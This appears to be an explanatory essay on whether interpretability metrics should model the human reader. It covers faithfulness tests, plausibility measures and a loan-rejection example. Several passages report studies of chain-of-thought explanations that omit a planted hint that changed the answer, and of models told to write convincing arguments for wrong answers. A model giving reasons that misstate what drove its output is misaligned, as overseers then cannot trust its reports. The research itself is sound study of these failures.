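# Should interpretability metrics include a model of the human who reads the explanation?

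## What an explanation score measures and who reads the explanation

Machine-learning models usually return an answer without showing how they reached it. Explainable AI, or interpretability research, tries to fill that gap. An explanation is any account of why a model behaved as it did, and an explanation score is a number that rates the explanation so that researchers can compare explanation methods. Most scores compare the explanation with the model it describes and leave out the reader, meaning whoever uses the explanation to form a belief about the model.

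Take a rejected loan. US law requires a lender that turns an applicant down to list its principal reasons, and researchers have proposed explanation methods for producing that list when a model made the decision, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants out of 100 and rejects everyone below 50. A reference applicant with ordinary finances scores 62. The rejected applicant scores 31, and the explanation splits the difference among six features:

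| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| High debt relative to income | −12 |
| Missed payment in the past year | −12 |
| Short credit history | −9 |
| Several recent credit applications | −4 |
| Income | +5 |
| Years in current job | +1 |

A reviewer at the bank reads this explanation and has to decide whether to trust the model with next month's applications. The reviewer is an overseer, a reader who must approve, correct or stop the model. The applicant also reads the explanation, but wants to know what would have to change to get a different decision.

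The table is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Other explanations highlight the words in a text that mattered most to the model. A neuron description is a short phrase for what makes one unit in a neural network respond. A written reason is free text, such as the chain of thought a language model writes before its answer.

### From the model to the reader's belief

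Each case involves a model, an explanation of it, and the belief a reader forms from the explanation. Any two of these can fail to match, so there are three mismatches to measure.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's behaviour. A common test is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the input or the model and checking how the output changes. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful.

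Uptake is how well the reader's belief matches the explanation, meaning how much of the content the reader notices and understands correctly. It can be poor even when the content is a single colour on a single word. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 150 short review sentences to each of 50 crowdworkers, with every word shaded to show its importance, and asked how important one of the words had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading already gave the answer, but the 7,500 ratings also depended on the word's length, the sentence's length and how far the participant had got in the experiment. The shades were random and didn't come from a real model, so an unfaithful explanation cannot have caused the distortion.

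Simulatability compares the belief with the model directly: how well can a reader predict the model's outputs after seeing explanations? *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, has a version of it under the name "explanation utility":

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The subtraction matters because a reviewer who knows lending can guess many of the model's rejections from the application alone, and those guesses shouldn't count toward the explanation's score.

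A faithful explanation, even when read correctly, does not always leave the reader with a true belief about the model. Suppose the bank's model takes off a total of 24 points if an applicant has high debt, a missed payment, or both. The explanation method uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory. It switches the features from the reference applicant's values to the rejected applicant's, one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. In half of the orders, debt comes before the missed payment and accounts for all 24 points. In the other half, it accounts for none. The average for debt is 12, so the 12 in the table is exactly right.

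The reviewer then gets a second file, identical except that this applicant has low debt and a long credit history. Adding back 12 and 9 gives 52, which would be an approval, but the model gives 40 and rejects the applicant because the missed payment still lowers the score by the full 24.

The reviewer read every number correctly but treated an average contribution as the effect of a change. Specialists make the same mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions.

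*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that produced the same gap. It used two models simple enough to inspect completely, a logistic regression and a decision tree, so every explanation was faithful by construction. Two hundred people in the UK saw explanations of predictions about disease risk and judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each biomarker overall. 68% answered correctly about what the chart did contain. But many also judged statements such as "higher BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk" to be true or false, although the chart didn't show the direction of any effect. Across all the explanations, "cannot infer" was the right answer to four questions in eight, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. People who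 over-read the bar chart were more confident than those who saw its limits.

About four in five of these participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and people tend to get questions wrong in any subject when the right answer is "cannot infer". A bank's reviewer might well do better. Still, the explanations that participants understood best, the bar chart and a picture of how two features changed the prediction, were also among the ones they read too much into most, which suggests that making an explanation easy to read doesn't prevent this mistake.

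Some text classifiers work in two steps. One component highlights words, and a second predicts the class from those words alone. Researchers generally accept the highlights as faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the first component could choose the class itself and encode it in the position of the highlights, for instance by highlighting the start of a text for one class and the end for another. They trained a separate classifier on the positions of the highlights alone. For one system that sorted news articles into four topics, this classifier recovered the model's decision 41% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This does not prove that the predictor used such a code, but a reader who assumes the highlighted words mattered for their meaning is relying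 on something that the accepted test of faithfulness does not check.

Even with perfect simulatability, the reviewer would still have to judge whether the model's decisions are right. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that explanations alone can teach people a model's decision boundary but not where the model errs. To recognize errors, the reader also needs some knowledge of the task, in this case of who repays loans.

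### Who takes part in an evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how closely they match real use, and most later work uses these levels.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Loan reviewers would work through actual files, with and without explanations, and the experimenter would count how many faulty decisions they caught.
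- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task. Volunteers might see an application and an explanation and predict what the model decided, an exercise that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A formula stands in for explanation quality, such as the number of features in the list or the drop in the model's score when somebody deletes the top three.

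Uptake and simulatability belong to the human-grounded level, at least when real people read the explanations. Tests of faithfulness belong to the functionally grounded level, which is the least expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that a formula at this level is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated it, a condition that later work has often ignored. In their example, a method that makes a model sparser counts as progress only if somebody has already shown that sparser models are easier to understand.

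Most published scores fall at the functionally-grounded level. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications on metrics that need no human participants and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They still call evaluation with people the gold standard for whether explanations help anyone. Evaluation on real tasks is the least common. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, found it rare and attributed this to the time it takes and the need to design each study around one application.

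Tests of any kind with people are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned something like a user evaluation, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a study with people. That figure is almost certainly too low. The search paired words like "user" and "human" with "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" and a few others, but not with "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), covered about 300 papers from leading conferences. According to Suh and colleagues, it found that one in five had tested with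 actual users. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked good. One in five is probably the better guide to papers that propose new methods at good venues.

People in the field know this, and in 2025 a group of them met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to work on the design of evaluation experiments. The seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), includes a talk by Simone Stumpf titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", in which Stumpf points out that many studies never involve humans. Another participant, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found proposals to measure nearly 250 properties. Speith asked evaluators to be clearer about whether they are measuring understanding of the explanation, of the output, or of the model. A reader can understand the explanation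 without understanding the model, as the loan reviewer did.

### Should the reader be in the score?

A researcher computes a reader-free score from the model and the explanation alone, with no stated assumption about a reader. Some researchers think a measure of faithfulness must be reader-free. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures its plausibility and has no place in a test of its faithfulness. They reason that anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

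They distrust users' performance for a related reason. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but learn nothing true about how the model works. This is a good example against scoring explanations by decision quality. It is weaker against simulatability, because random highlights would not help anyone predict what the model does with an input they have not seen.

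A score that doesn't involve a reader comes out the same whoever runs it, whereas people's ratings of a single explanation vary with the task and their cultural background, as Dembinsky and colleagues note. The Dagstuhl group therefore concluded that researchers should establish that an explanation is mathematically sound before spending money on user studies.

The opposing view is that a score should account for the reader because explanations are meant to be understood. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and a score that leaves out the human cannot measure whether a method has achieved this. Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a signal that nobody has confirmed receiving. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) adds that in high-stakes settings people can act on an explanation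 only if it fits concepts they already have.

A stronger form of this objection is that reader-free scores still depend on assumptions about the reader, which nobody has stated. Schuff and colleagues observe that researchers who work on explaining language models generally assume, without saying so, that people interpret the explanation correctly. This means assuming an ideal reader, who uses all the information in an explanation without error. An ideal reader is useful as an upper limit for real readers, but is a poor description of the loan reviewer. Rewarding short explanations requires a different assumption, because brevity helps only if readers have limited time or memory.

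Even faithfulness may depend on how the reader interprets an explanation. The −12 for debt is exact if it means a fair share of a total that six features produced together, but false if it means that low debt alone would have added 12 points, because low debt alone would have added nothing. Shanklin and colleagues show that three well-known faithfulness tests can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they trace such conflicts partly to differences in how the tests interpret the explanation. They propose looking to the setting, including its legal rules and purposes, rather than modelling readers. But in a notice to a rejected applicant, it is hard to separate what the list means from what the applicant will take it to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg had moved some way towards this view within two months of their warning about human judgement. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*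 describes the requirement of faithfulness as "vague and incomplete" and asks that explanations also fit the behaviour people will attribute to the model because of them.

The two camps are closer than they sound, because hardly anyone wants to decide faithfulness by a vote among readers. They disagree about whether a score computed without a reader is enough to rank methods that people are going to use. A score could include a reader model, which is an explicit and testable description of how a reader attends to, interprets and uses an explanation. This would not require asking people what they like. Search engine metrics have long included an equivalent user model, which describes how a searcher moves through a list of results. It often uses a continuation probability, the chance that someone who has read one item goes on to the next.

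A reader model is worth having only if readers make predictable errors, and some evidence suggests they do. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their 7,500 ratings and used it to make words darker or lighter to offset the expected misreading. This reduced the drift in people's ratings during the experiment. They corrected the effect of word length more simply, by replacing the shading with bar charts.

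## Scoring an explanation without a reader

Most reader-free tests of faithfulness are versions of ablation. If an explanation names the features that produced an output, removing those features should change the output more than removing others. Researchers can also change the model's weights or edit a written reason.

### Removing the features that an explanation names

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, with two scores that researchers still use. An explanation in this benchmark is a rationale r, meaning a set of words picked out of the input x. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen class when it sees the whole input. The researcher runs the model again on the input without the rationale, written x∖r, and once more on the rationale alone:

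comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model's prediction depended on the words in the explanation. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means those words alone were nearly enough to produce the prediction.

The bank's loan model can show how this works. It gives the rejected applicant 31 points out of 100, so count the missing 69 points as support for rejection. An application can't simply leave out a feature, so removing one means resetting it to the reference applicant's value. The model takes off 24 points for high debt, a missed payment or both, and another 9 for a short credit history. Here are two explanations that each name two reasons:

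| Reasons named | Support for rejection without them | Comprehensiveness | Support with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, missed payment | 45 | 24 | 62 | 7 |
| Missed payment, short credit history | 60 | 9 | 71 | −2 |

The first explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness because the 24-point penalty disappears only when both of its triggers are removed. The second scores higher on sufficiency because one trigger is enough to produce the whole penalty, which leaves room to list another reason. Each explanation lists only factors that the model used.

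A feature attribution covers every feature, so the researcher has to choose where to cut the list before computing either score. If the bank's list stops at its first entry, high debt, comprehensiveness is 0 because the missed payment still triggers the full penalty. If it stops at the second, comprehensiveness is 24. To make the scores depend less on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

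Deletion and insertion curves apply the same idea one feature at a time. For a deletion curve, the researcher removes features in order of rank and plots the model's output, which should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful. For an insertion curve, the researcher starts from the reference and restores features in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. With the bank's ranking of debt, missed payment and credit history, support for rejection goes 69, 69, 45, 36 under deletion and 38, 62, 62, 71 under insertion. Moving credit history up to second place changes these to 69, 69, 60, 36 and 38, 62, 71, 71, so the new ranking scores worse on deletion but better on insertion.

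The conflict also appears in the ERASER results. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each word's representation affects the output, and by attention, the weights a model uses to combine words. Gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five, by only 0.009 to 0.015. A third method, LIME, beat both on both scores on six datasets, so the same method can lead on both scores when it is well ahead. But LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs, which gives it an advantage on tests that also perturb the input.

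### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and generates the explanation again at each stage. Randomising destroys what the model learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot have depended on it. Some well-known methods for images failed because their heat maps barely changed.

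A method can fail this check, but passing it shows little about whether its explanations are right. If the bank scrambled its model's weights and got a different list of reasons, it would learn that the list depends on the weights, but not whether the original list was right.

### Changing the input and checking the written reason

Researchers can test a written explanation by editing the input and checking whether the explanation reflects the change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this test to eight models that answer questions about images. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, from a photograph. Each model answers the same question about both photographs and explains each answer. A separate language model then checks whether either explanation mentions the removed object.

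The simple version counts a failure only when the answer flips and neither explanation mentions the object. Its score is the share of all cases without such a failure, and many models scored close to the maximum. A model can score this high just because its answers rarely flip. If the answer flips in 5 cases out of 100 and the explanations never mention the object, the score is still 0.95.

A correlational version uses all the cases. It measures how far the edit moved the model's probabilities over the possible answers (half the sum of the absolute changes) and correlates this with whether the explanations mention the object. Explanations score well if they mention influential objects more often than uninfluential ones. On this measure, explanations the models wrote after answering scored higher than reasoning they wrote beforehand, even though only the earlier reasoning could have influenced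 the answer.

A related test plants a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its chain of thought doesn't mention the professor, the chain of thought counts as unfaithful.

Other tests keep the question fixed and change the chain of thought. The researcher cuts it short, inserts a mistake, paraphrases it or replaces it with dots, then checks whether the answer changes. Paraphrasing should not change the answer, but the other three edits should if the model was using the text. In a more invasive test, the researcher retrains the model to forget the content of one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

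### How far the tests agree

Two tests of the same property should mostly pass and fail the same explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two faithfulness tests for written explanations on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The tests disagreed on 36% to 54% of the questions, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

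The hint test is especially harsh. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran it on three small models and three sets of reasoning questions, and it marked at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting. They then ran other tests on the chains that had failed. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. For one of the models, at least half of the cases that the forgetting test could handle passed it. This test is lenient, though, because a chain of thought passes if forgetting any single step changes the answer.

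Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. When they drew repeated samples from one model, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its samples would reach the same figure. Their better evidence is that extra samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or a visual mark, so something about the professor's opinion does make it easier for models to acknowledge. Still, someone who reads only one chain of thought doesn't benefit from the other 15.

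Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied whether training a model to score better on one of these tests also changes its scores on the others. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, trained three models on the results, and then measured the models with the other tests. Among the four tests that tamper with the reasoning text, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. If the tests were unrelated, we would expect improvement in about 36 cases on each dataset.

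Training models to respond to inserted mistakes lowered their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that training a model to react to changes in its reasoning can also make it react to harmless rewording. Training on the forgetting test improved scores on other tests more reliably. Sun and colleagues measured its effect on the four text-tampering tests and a fifth test, which leaves the text alone and compares how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the reasoning. Scores on these five improved in 24 of 30 cases on the first dataset and 23 of 25 on the second. The tests therefore have something in common, but a good result on one is a poor predictor of the result on another.

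### Technical failures and repairs

Some of this disagreement comes from the ablations. A sentence without its five most important words is no longer normal English, and a model that wasn't trained on text like it may change its answer for that reason alone. Cutting off a chain of thought mid-sentence causes the same problem.

One fix is to delete the features from the training data as well and train a new model, so that it is used to inputs with those gaps. DeYoung and colleagues chose not to retrain. Retraining takes more compute, and it means testing a different model. If a bank retrained its model without debt figures, the new model might rely more on missed payments, and testing it would reveal little about the model that rejected the applicant.

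Another fix is to make realistic edits and separately measure the effect of the editing process itself. The study of image models also ran photographs through its editor with an instruction to change nothing. Removing an object changed the models' answers more than this did, so artefacts of the editor cannot explain the whole effect.

The value that replaces a removed feature also affects the score. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) hid some of the expensive test results of 307 patients with complete records and filled the gaps in five ways. Depending on the method, between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to the hidden results. Adding a flag to mark a result as missing reduced this share the most but did not eliminate it.

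Kamalov counts this as unfaithful. But the filled-in values went into the model and affected its output, so the attribution may describe the computation accurately and still mislead a doctor who thinks it describes the patient. Because the real results existed, Kamalov could restore them and check whether each missing test would have changed the prediction.

For loans, the replacement values come from a reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, who illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. Official guidance on the US rules gives a different example, the average among applicants at or just above the passing score. If that average applicant has a credit history as short as the rejected applicant's, credit history is not listed as a reason for the rejection.

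The hardest problem is that nobody has the true explanation to check the tests against. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compares a common score with human annotators' labels for 633 chains of thought. The score is computed by removing one reasoning step at a time and averaging the change in the answer's probability. It ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking chains by whether the answer was correct gave 70%, because most of the unfaithful reasoning that annotators found led to wrong answers.

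Angdembay and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the reversal. A model that has really solved a problem can often recover the answer when one step is missing, so it gets a lower score for being robust. Human labels are a doubtful standard here because annotators cannot see the computation either. But the reversal also appeared on chains of thought where the researchers had planted a hint and knew it had changed the answer.

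A better standard is a model whose reasons the experimenter controls. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should answer no because it treats her as a researcher, and the other because it treats her as a lawyer. The explanation "She is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven faithfulness tests on four tasks and two models, and counted how often each test gave the faithful explanation the higher score.

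No test beat 50% in every setting. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly better than chance in five of eight. The counterfactual test, which inserted a random word and checked whether the explanation mentioned it, scored 0% everywhere, probably because it gave both explanations the same mark. It could only output pass or fail, and ties counted as failures. The test that replaced the reasoning with dots went from 1% to 82% on one task when Zaman and Srivastava measured the change in probability instead of whether the answer flipped.

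These results depend on whether the beliefs were successfully planted. In the main experiments, the researchers planted them through the prompt and checked whether each version assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on the Rihanna-style questions, but it did so less than half the time on a task about capital cities, so the scores on that task provide little evidence about the tests.

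*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) planted shortcuts in image training data. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added a coloured square, a type of background or a tint that matched the correct label up to 95% of the time. Accuracy fell when they broke the match, which confirmed that the model had learned the shortcut. The shortcut is therefore a known cue to look for in an explanation, but a model can use it together with the clothes, so the complete explanation is still not known.

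### Where the reader comes in

The formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't include a reader, but someone has to choose how many words to delete. For its single cut-off, ERASER uses the average number of words that human annotators highlighted in each dataset. Averaging over five cut-offs still involves an assumption about the reader. The top 1% of words count in all five and the bottom half never count, which would suit someone who reads the words in ranked order and stops by the halfway point.

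These two scores need a limit on the explanation's length. An explanation that named all six of the bank's features would have a comprehensiveness of 31 and a sufficiency of 0, better on both than the one that named debt and the missed payment, but the applicant would not learn from it which features mattered. A researcher could publish the scores for every length and leave the choice open, but anyone who wants a single ranking of methods has to decide how much of a burden an extra reason puts on the reader.

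That decision can change which reasons people get. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the model's measure of risk, but only in combination. Two other problems add 3 and 2.5 independently. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving each credit factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons leaves out both factors. Fixing either one would have helped the applicant more than fixing either problem on the notice.

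It is possible to avoid the cut-off altogether. A score called infidelity changes the input at random, adds up the attributions of the changed features, and compares the total with the actual change in output:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Infidelity counts every feature, and the explanation's length does not matter. But it treats an attribution as the effect of a change, which is how the loan reviewer misread the bank's list. When the random change resets only debt, the correct Shapley value of 12 counts as a squared error of 144. A researcher who uses infidelity therefore replaces an assumption about how far people read with one about what they take the numbers to mean.

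Scoring an attribution requires an assumption about how to read its numbers, because the attribution is right or wrong only under some reading of them. It also requires a choice of reference, because asking why an applicant was rejected always means asking why they were rejected rather than given some other outcome. Weight randomisation, which tests whether an explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised, requires a rule for when two explanations count as the same, since two heat maps can look alike to a person and still rank the pixels differently.

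When a model explains itself in writing, the reader is often software. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, and used three automatic classifiers to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A list of text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74% of cases, and the same patterns backed up by a panel of three language models found one in 83%. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, was told to check whether the hint had served as a reason and was not just mentioned in passing, and it found an acknowledgement in 70%.

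The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, at 97% for the panel method and 54% for Claude. In 883 of those cases only the panel method detected an acknowledgement, and in 2 only Claude did. One of the 12 models Young tested ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude.

Tests that tamper with a model's chain of thought don't need a reader, since nobody has to interpret the text to see whether the answer changed. They show that the answer depends on the text, but a chain of thought could misdescribe the model's reasons and still pass. Checking whether a written reason is true requires a reader of some kind to interpret it.

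## Why a reader's approval is not evidence of faithfulness

The simplest way to involve a reader is to show people an explanation and ask how good it is. Jacovi and Goldberg object that their answers measure only plausibility. They want researchers to define and test plausibility separately from faithfulness.

A judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believe that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons the model never had. Jacovi and Goldberg had cases like this in mind, and they think this could be the worst case of all. Systems that carry this risk are easy to build. Some attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to write what a person would have said, but the training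 does not guarantee that the text describes what the model did.

### The premises of the argument

Jacovi and Goldberg give the argument itself in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the model's output.
2. People who need an explanation don't know what that process was.
3. When they judge the explanation, they must compare it with something else, namely their own idea of how to do the task.
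4. Agreement with that idea is plausibility, so plausibility is what their judgement measures.

For the same reason, researchers can't test faithfulness against a gold standard, a set of explanations written or marked by people and used as an answer key. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. An annotator's account of why the right answer is right can't describe how a model arrived at a wrong one.

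The second premise is too strong. Researchers who plant a shortcut in training data know part of what their model has learned. A loan reviewer who has watched the bank's model decide 500 applications also knows something about it. If the model had rejected rich and poor applicants equally often, the reviewer would be right to distrust an explanation that gave income as the main reason. But in both cases the person has evidence about the model that didn't come from the explanation. The argument still works with the weaker premise that someone's judgement is evidence of faithfulness only as far as they have such evidence. And a person who has it would do better to turn it into a test than to rate the explanation.

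The third step also does not fully establish the conclusion. People's idea of how to do a task might be a decent guess at how the model does it, particularly if the model learned from human decisions. Plausible explanations would then tend to be faithful, and approval would be weak evidence of faithfulness. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### How researchers measure plausibility

One common method is to ask people to mark the words or image regions that justify an answer, then compute how far the explanation overlaps with their marks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of HateExplain, a dataset in which annotators highlighted the text that justified their decisions. A standard measure of overlap is intersection over union:

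overlap = features in both lists ÷ features in either list

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites an earlier review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review.

Suppose the bank trains a second model that penalizes people for applying in the middle of the night. Experienced lenders mark the three facts they think should count against an applicant: high debt, a missed payment and a short credit history. A faithful explanation of the second model lists the time of application, high debt and the missed payment. Two of the four reasons that appear on either list are on both, so the explanation's overlap score is 0.5. An unfaithful explanation that replaces the time of application with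 the short credit history scores 1. If the bank chose its explanation method by overlap, it would choose the one that hid the penalty for applying at night.

The other common method is to ask people to rate explanations. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared ratings with overlap. For each image, they asked ten crowdworkers to draw around the areas that best showed the target, then combined the drawings, giving more weight to areas that more people had chosen. They generated heat maps of what an image classifier had used in pictures of cats and dogs, and asked 200 other crowdworkers to rate the heat maps from 1 to 10. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with closeness to the combined drawings, but only 0.27 with closeness to a plain outline of the animal. The result therefore depends a good deal on which measure of plausibility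 a researcher picks.

The raters were also harder on heat maps that missed part of the animal than on heat maps that spilled onto the background. But a spill may show that the model relies on the background, which an overseer needs to notice. Comparing heat maps with the drawings has a similar problem. Mohseni and colleagues trimmed the drawings to the animal's outline to remove the effects of shaky hands, so a heat map can never score higher by highlighting the background, even if the model used it. They do warn that their benchmark isn't meant to measure faithfulness.

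A single set of marks has problems even as a measure of plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that medical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor would see flawed reasoning. In a task like detecting hate speech, annotators with different backgrounds give different and equally defensible reasons, and a single reference explanation hides that variation.

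Jin and colleagues argue that measuring an explanation's overlap with human annotations judges it by the wrong standard. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there. Human labels are a reasonable way to check whether a model recognizes cats, but an explanation of that model should be checked against what the model did. A higher overlap score could therefore mean that the model has started to use more sensible features, or that the explanation method has started to produce more sensible-looking explanations of the same model.

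### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

If approval tracked the truth even loosely, people should find explanations of wrong answers less convincing than explanations of right ones. Three experiments have tested this.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked a second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions and told language models to argue that it was correct. GPT-3.5 had to defend "trouble" as the thing that a government sometimes has too much of, although "control" was also an option. Three crowdworkers rated how convincing each wrong answer was, before and after reading the explanation, by choosing 1, 3 or 5. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, while those of two other models raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10. The ratings before the explanation should have been about equal for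 all three models, because the questions were the same, but they ranged from 2.96 to 3.74. That difference is larger than the increase from any model's explanations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 commonsense questions from two datasets, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against every answer. People gave 3,000 ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). With an argument in their favour, wrong answers were rated on average 0.47 points higher on one dataset and 0.45 on the other than in an earlier study that showed no arguments. They were also rated 0.9 to 1.0 points higher than the same answers with an argument against them. None of these arguments contained new evidence about the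 situation in the question.

Arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for the obvious, listeners wonder why it needs arguing. If so, an explanation can lose approval just by being unnecessary.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation for each question. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on. About 65% of the time, they based it on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. When people relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

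Before the experiment, Fan and colleagues removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, so their sample was more persuasive than usual. People who already knew an answer would also tend to say they had relied on their own knowledge, so the other group would be mostly people who couldn't check the answer. But people who can't check an answer are the ones who most need a reliable explanation.

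These three experiments show that readers' approval is poor evidence that an answer is right. They did not score faithfulness, which is different because a model can give a faithful account of bad reasoning. But they have some bearing on faithfulness, because the researchers decided which answer the language model would defend. Whether that answer was right or wrong, the explanations were unfaithful accounts of why the model gave it, since the real reason was the researchers' instruction. Many readers still found the explanations convincing.

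### Training a model to have plausible explanations

A more direct way to separate the two properties is to raise plausibility on purpose and see whether anything else improves. Dembinsky and colleagues did this with their image models. The training photographs contained a planted shortcut, such as a coloured square or a type of background, that a model could use to identify the item of clothing.

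Dembinsky and colleagues compared two ways of steering a model back to the clothes. One changes the explanation by penalizing the model during training if its attribution falls outside the outline of the clothes or doesn't match it. The other changes the data, for example by also training the model on images that show only the clothes. They measured plausibility as the share of the attribution that fell inside the outline, and robustness as accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the label.

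Penalising the explanation raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6. Training on images of the clothes alone raised plausibility less and accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points. These accuracy gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each training method by its accuracy on the same test images. Even so, the method that raised plausibility most did little to stop the models from relying on shortcuts.

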